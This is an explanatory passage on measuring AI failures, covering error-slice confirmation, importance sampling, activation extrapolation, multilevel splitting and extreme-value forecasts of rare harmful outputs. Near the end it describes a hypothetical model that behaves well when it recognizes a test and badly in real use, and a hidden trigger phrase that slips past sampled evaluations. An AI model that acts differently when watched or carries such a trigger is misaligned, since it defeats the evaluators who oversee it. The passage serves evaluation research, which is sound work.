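In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested a procedure for separating real patterns from such accidents. The evaluator lists yes-or-no properties of the questions before looking at the errors and divides the questions into two sets. In the first set, the procedure compares error rates between questions with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes-or-no labels among the questions to measure how large a difference can arise by chance. Properties that pass this check must also show a difference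 of at least 10 points in the same direction in the second set.

In a test with 160 questions about linked tables, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 65% wrong when the answer required a long chain of lookups and 7.5% wrong otherwise. The procedure confirmed this pattern and five others, four of which were variations on it. It confirmed no patterns on questions from two public benchmarks. An ordinary slice-search program had found groups with error rates of 85% to 93% in one of those benchmarks, and someone might have reported them as serious weaknesses.

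A separate analysis of the same benchmark shows how much a second set can change the result. Of 34 properties, 20 were associated with a difference of at least 10 points in the first set, but only one of these exceeded the threshold obtained from shuffled labels. Questions about texts dense with names had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest in the first set, but only 5 points lower in the second. Repantis and colleagues consider this consistent with selection having exaggerated the first difference, though it does not prove that the true difference is zero.

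Shuffling labels had no advantage over the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, an established correction for multiple tests that found the same six patterns. When the researchers removed all real associations, the label-shuffling procedure still reported at least one pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of audits, compared with 1.4% to 1.6% for the established correction with the same second-set check. An operator can therefore use the standard correction instead of designing a new one.

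The larger problem was that the procedure missed real differences. In simulations with the same numbers of questions, it confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. A detection rate of about 80% required a difference of 36 to 47 points, even though the affected group made up half of the questions. Substantial weaknesses could therefore exist even when the procedure confirmed none. For a group as rare as drug doses, 160 random conversations would usually contain only one or two cases, too few to test.

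An operator can confirm a weakness much more easily once there is a specific group to check and more cases can be collected from it. Suppose a search suggests that System A is weak on drug doses, and the operator decides in advance to treat this as confirmed if the system answers at least four of 30 new dose questions incorrectly. If the true error rate were only 4%, as on routine questions, the chance of a false confirmation would be 3%. With System A's actual rate of 40%, the chance of missing the weakness is below 0.1%. Confirming a milder weakness takes more cases, since the same test would miss a group with a 14% error rate 38% of the time.

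The source of the fresh questions determines what else the operator learns. If they are a random sample of dose questions that users asked, the share of wrong answers estimates the error rate in use, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points if the true rate is 40%. If a pharmacist or an auditing agent wrote them, the test can confirm that the system is weak on questions of that kind, but it can't show how often users encounter the weakness.

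## Estimating failures too rare to meet by sampling

Thirty fresh questions are enough to confirm a weakness like System A's 40% error rate on drug doses, but they would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million conversations. Suppose, in another invented case, that System A recommends a fatal dose that often. A random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 0.1% chance of containing even one, but a billion conversations would contain about 1,000.

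If 1,000 conversations contain no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, or three million failures in a billion conversations. To measure a failure probability μ with a relative standard error of 10%, an evaluator needs about 100/μ random samples. That is 100 million samples for a one-in-a-million failure and 100 billion for a one-in-a-billion failure.

### Rare inputs and rare replies

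A failure can be rare because few inputs cause it or because the system seldom gives the bad reply to any input. Let D(x) be the probability that a user sends input x, and let π(x) be the probability that the system's reply to x is a failure. Then

μ = Σₓ D(x)π(x).

A system that always fails on one input in a million and never on the others has μ = 0.000001, and so does a system with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each input. If the failures come from rare inputs, the operator can block those inputs once someone finds them, but a malicious user who finds one can cause the failure at will. If every input carries the same small risk, the operator has no specific inputs to block, and the evaluator can study the failure by sampling many replies to a single input. At temperature 0, the risk depends almost entirely on which input the system receives.

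### Importance sampling

Importance sampling extends the reweighting used in stratified inspection from regions to individual cases. Let y be a case (an input, a reply or both), p(y) its actual probability, and Φ(y) a detector that gives 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The evaluator draws N cases from a different distribution q, called the proposal, in which failures are more common. The estimate is

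μ̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ (p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)) Φ(yᵢ).

The ratio p/q is the case's importance weight. The expected value of each term is

Σᵧ q(y) × (p(y)/q(y)) × Φ(y) = Σᵧ p(y)Φ(y) = μ,

so the estimate is unbiased. The cancellation requires q(y) to be above zero for every failure that can occur under p.

Suppose a proposal makes every kind of fatal dose 300,000 times as likely, so that fatal doses make up 30% of its samples. A run of 1,000 samples then contains about 300 failures, each with a weight of 1/300,000. The estimated failure rate has a relative standard error of about 5%. Plain sampling would need about 430 million conversations for the same precision.

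A proposal that misses a kind of failure is much less useful. Suppose System A confuses micrograms with milligrams in one conversation in ten million, and reads a child's weight in pounds as kilograms in nine in ten million. The proposal raises the microgram error to 30% of samples but leaves the weight error at one in a million. Nearly every run of 1,000 samples then contains no weight errors and gives an estimate of about one in ten million, a tenth of the true value. These estimates differ by only about 5% between runs, so they look precise. About one run in 1,000 includes a weight error, and its estimate is roughly 900 times too high. The estimates average to the true value, but almost no single run comes near it. If the proposal never produced weight errors, even the average would be a tenth of the true value, and drawing more samples would not help.

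Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

Var(μ̂) = (μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the share of the proposal's samples that are failures. The χ² term measures how much the proposal's mix of failures differs from the real mix, and is zero if the two match. With r at 30%, (1 − r)/r is only 2.3, but in the example with two causes χ² is about 243,000. The evaluator would not notice, because the proposal hardly ever draws the samples that would reveal a large χ².

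### Small models and single tokens

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the problem in a setting where they could check the answers. They gave three small language models, with one, two and four layers, random inputs from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, Spanish words and fragments of Python code. The rare event was a particular token receiving the highest logit, the score used to choose the next token. The models always chose the token with the highest logit, so all the randomness came from the inputs.

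The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to establish the true probabilities. They then selected up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 65,000 model runs per estimate, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. One keeps the positions in the input independent but makes a token more likely at a position if it tends to raise the target's logit there. It estimates this effect from gradients, which indicate how the logit would respond to a small change in the input. It cannot represent combinations, such as a target that becomes likely only when the last two tokens are the same. The other method scores whole inputs:

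q(x) ∝ p(x) × e^(Mₜ(x)/T),

where Mₜ(x) is the target's logit and T controls how strongly the proposal favors high logits. The formula has the same form as the one for training with a KL penalty, but here the evaluator seeks out rare outputs on purpose and then corrects for the search. Nobody can sample directly from this distribution, so the method takes a random walk that changes one token at a time and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that produces the right proportions in the long run.

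The other two methods use activation extrapolation. They record the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) or its logits on ordinary inputs and use them to estimate how often the rare event would occur. The simpler one measures the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, fits a normal curve to these gaps, and estimates the probability from the curve's tail.

Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so n samples produce n² artificial activations, and counts how many would make the model write the target token. If the parts are independent and contribute equally to the event, an event of probability μ needs about 1/√μ samples instead of 1/μ. For a one-in-100-million event, that is 10,000 samples instead of 100 million. But uncorrelated parts need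 not be independent. Giving QLD many more samples improved it only up to a point, and it still did worse than importance sampling.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss,

μ/μ̂ − ln(μ/μ̂) − 1,

which is a proper scoring rule. It is 0 for a correct estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

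| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every size, and the random walk was clearly the best method on the largest model. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models responding more to combinations of tokens. Even so, an average loss of 1.48 is slightly worse than overestimating every probability tenfold. Which of the two importance samplers did better also depended on the distribution. On the four-layer model, the random walk had a loss of 0.55 for prompts that taught a simple pattern, compared with 2.30 for independent tokens, but it did worse on Spanish words (2.19 versus 1.66).

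### Why estimate a failure without finding one

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), remain interested in activation extrapolation although it performed worse than importance sampling. If an importance sampler finds no failures, its estimate is zero, whatever the true probability.

Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a string of 256 bits. It is computationally infeasible to find an input that produces a particular string, but easy to estimate how often that string appears. The outputs behave as if they were random, so each string has a probability of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. A method that reasons about how a model works could in principle also estimate the probability of failures that no search can find.

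ARC is concerned about a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test and badly in real use. Evaluators may be unable to imitate real use convincingly, but they could define a distribution of inputs so broad that it gives every possible real input at least a tiny probability, and then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic. Wu and Hilton note that catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that the model could not meet the definition by accident.

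Developers could also use these estimates in training, by adjusting a model to lower the estimated probability of a failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding failures and training on them, which is the standard method of adversarial training. Training with an estimate that needs no examples could reduce failures that adversarial training never finds.

The hash example shows that one of the two problems can be solved without solving the other, but it doesn't show that this happens in language models. None of the methods tested so far comes close to what ARC wants. QLD uses only activations from ordinary inputs, and these samples may contain no information about a trigger that produces activations unlike any of them.

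### Scoring estimates that may be zero

The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, and several of the methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula they had fitted to the true probabilities of other target tokens. Someone estimating the risk of a real system would not have those probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, removed the need for this adjustment with a loss that stays finite:

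B(μ, μ̂) = ∫ (t − μ)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = μ to t = μ̂.

The small constant ε prevents the penalty from becoming infinite at zero. The exponent α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. With ε = 0, an α of 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and an α of 1.5 penalizes estimates that are ten times too high and ten times too low equally. Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by μ^(α−2) to stop the more common events from dominating or vanishing in the average. This weight depends on the true probability but not on the estimate, so an honest estimate still gets the best score.

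The penalty for an estimate of zero depends heavily on ε. With α = 1.5 and the ε from Parulekar and Liu's main comparison (3.5 × 10⁻¹²), a tenfold error adds a penalty of about 3 points. For an estimate of zero, the penalty is about 30 points if the true probability is one in a billion and 1,065 if it is one in a million. A few zeros can therefore determine a method's average. Parulekar and Liu report that their rankings stayed the same when they varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

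Scoring repeated estimates of the same event is also difficult. In the example with two causes, the average squared relative error is about 810, almost all of it from the one run in 1,000 that includes a weight error. An evaluator who repeated the estimate 100 times would have a 90% chance of missing such a run and finding an average of about 0.81. Yang and colleagues instead use the 95th percentile of |log₁₀(μ̂/μ)|. A value of 1 means that 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth, and an estimate of zero counts as an infinite error. This measure is more stable but more forgiving, since a proposal that always misses half of the failures scores only about 0.3.

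### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu also tested a method that reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Let s be a score that measures how close a case is to failure, with failure at s ≥ 0, and let L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0 be intermediate levels. Then

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

If one case in ten passes each level, six levels give a probability of one in a million, and an evaluator can estimate each one-in-ten probability with a moderate sample. The method, adaptive multilevel splitting, starts with a population of cases and sets the first level so that some of them pass. It discards the rest, copies those that passed to restore the population, and randomly changes the copies without letting them fall below the level. It repeats these steps with higher levels until it reaches the failure region.

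Small random changes are hard to make in text, so Parulekar and Liu apply the method to activations. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to activations from ordinary inputs, and the random changes follow this distribution.

They used the same three models and eight input distributions as Wu and Hilton. When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. The importance samplers, which had done best in the original comparison, often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and this loss counted those zeros in full. When the loss penalized underestimates much more than overestimates, QLD beat splitting because its estimates are usually too high. A buyer deciding whether a risk is acceptable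 may well prefer an estimate that errs upward, but it could also lead a developer to spend time on failures that hardly ever occur.

The true values are uncertain for the rarest tokens. In 4.3 billion inputs, an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs about four times, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. The methods' errors are much larger. Parulekar and Liu consider it a fundamental problem that the activations found by splitting may not correspond to any text a user could write.

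### Rare replies to a fixed input

Other recent work estimates how often a model's random choice of words leads to a failure on a fixed input. According to Yang and colleagues, Angell and colleagues (2026) build a proposal distribution by shifting a model's activations to make harmful replies more common, then reweight the replies. For harmful replies with probabilities of around one in 10,000, this took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. The method needs examples of the harmful reply to begin with, which are hard to get if the reply is much rarer.

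Yang and colleagues avoid this requirement by training a modified copy of the model to serve as the proposal. In each of 300 steps, the copy writes 128 replies, and the program adjusts the copy's parameters to raise a surrogate. This is a signal that tends to increase as the failure becomes more likely, and the program can compute it even when no reply fails. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original model discourages the copy from concentrating on a few ways of failing. The penalty grows stronger when the importance weights become too uneven. After training, the evaluator computes the estimate from a new set of the copy's replies.

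The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion. In the main tests, the event was the appearance of a chosen token anywhere in a reply of 10 to 50 tokens. Such events are harmless, but their true probabilities are easy to calculate. At every step, the model assigns a probability to the chosen token, even if it writes a different one. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate from each ordinary reply.

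The table shows how many replies each method needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million.

| Model and reply length | Trained proposal | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million |
| GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million |
| Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 1,445 | 135 million |

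These counts exclude the 38,400 replies used to train each proposal. When Yang and colleagues included the computation used for training, the gain for 50-token replies from GPT-2 Small was still 949-fold, down from about 84,000-fold.

The gains were much smaller for events that required three tokens. If the tokens had to appear in a set order, the method needed up to 2,090 times fewer samples but at most 35 times less computing. If they could appear in any order, it needed up to 196 times fewer samples and at most 11 times less computing. For the more common of these events, training a proposal took more computing than it saved. For an ordered sequence with a probability of 0.26%, the method used about 59 times as much computing as plain sampling.

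The surrogate limits how far these results apply to real failures. For a single token, the researchers could use the token's own probability at each step, which is close to an ideal signal, but no comparable signal exists for a fatal dose. Yang and colleagues suggest using a condition that must hold for the failure to occur. If the failure is an agent deleting important data, for example, the surrogate could be the probability of a delete command. A surrogate that is too broad only wastes samples, but one that is too narrow leads to the kind of underestimate described above. This would happen if the surrogate tracked unit errors when most fatal doses come from misread weights. Yang and colleagues state that the penalty cannot recover failures that the surrogate systematically misses.

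### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A developer may only need to know whether any of the next 100,000 queries is likely to cause a failure, not the exact probability of one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make such forecasts from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries.

For each query, the researchers measure the elicitation probability π(x), defined earlier as the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behavior. They either sample many replies or calculate the probability of a specific reply from the model's token probabilities. One apparently safe query can be a thousand times as likely as another to produce the behavior, and a single yes-or-no result for each would not show the difference.

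They convert each elicitation probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln π),

which rises with π. According to extreme-value theory, the largest of many random values tends to follow one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the type named after Emil Gumbel. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ is then close to a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative slope a. Setting that share to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

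ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If the trend continues, the exponent shrinks by another third each time the queries become ten times rarer. One query in 10,000 then has an elicitation probability above 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has one above 1.7%. The developer can therefore forecast the risk from the worst of 100,000 queries without having seen a failure.

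In the main tests, a language model wrote queries requesting dangerous chemical and biological information. The researchers forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores.

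The method is usually informative, but its average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.

Another set of forecasts concerned the chance of at least one failure when the model replies once to each query, which is

1 − Πᵢ (1 − π(xᵢ)).

The risk of at least one failure can be high even if each query is very unlikely to cause one. With 100,000 queries that each have a one-in-100,000 chance of failure, the risk is 63%. Forecasts of this risk based on tests of 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

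A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to ordinary use by sampling whole replies instead of calculating the probability of one fixed sentence. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would fail more than half the time. None of the experiments checked the forecasts against ordinary user traffic, and the largest deployment they simulated was about a thousand times the size of the test.

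### What can make an estimate wrong

All of these methods depend on a detector. If fatal doses occur once in a million replies, a detector that also flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would make the estimate about 100 times too high. A proposal trained to trigger the detector could make this error hard to notice by filling its samples with harmless replies that the detector wrongly flags, just as training on a reward model favors replies that the reward model scores too highly.

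With importance sampling, people can read the flagged replies and set false alarms to zero before computing the average, but this doesn't recover failures the detector missed. Activation extrapolation needs no failing examples, but it also gives reviewers no replies to read.

These studies used simple detectors. Wu and Hilton, like Yang and colleagues, mostly looked for tokens, which a program can do without error. In the experiment with whole replies, Jones and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it contained a keyword, so a refusal that mentioned the keyword would also count. Wu and Hilton suggest that another language model could define more realistic failures, for example by judging whether code contains bugs. The estimate would then include that model's mistakes.

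An estimate over inputs also applies only to the distribution of inputs it was made from. If no input becomes more than R times as common, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of R, for the same reason that V cannot exceed max(vᵣ/wᵣ) × M. But a user who finds a failing input can share it. If one conversation in 10,000 then contains that input and the system always fails on it, a one-in-a-million failure becomes 100 times as common. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the kinds of queries change, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. They suggest updating forecasts continuously from real queries, which would help with gradual changes.

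Extrapolation also depends on the tail continuing smoothly. In the experiment with whole replies, Jones and colleagues found that many of the tails they plotted were close to a straight line, but not all. They expect the Gumbel type by analogy with how models improve during training, but they don't prove it. Multilevel splitting on activations relies on a similar assumption, and Parulekar and Liu trace some severe underestimates for hexadecimal inputs to a mismatch between the fitted distribution and the real tail.

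A hidden trigger would break the assumption. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes the system fail 90% of the time, while all other queries follow the line in the example above. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing the phrase, in which case the forecast failure rate for the riskiest of 100,000 queries would be about 1.7%. But those 100,000 queries have an 86% chance of including the phrase at least once, which would raise the true rate to 90%. Even a larger test of 10,000 queries, run to check the forecast, would have an 82% chance of missing the phrase.
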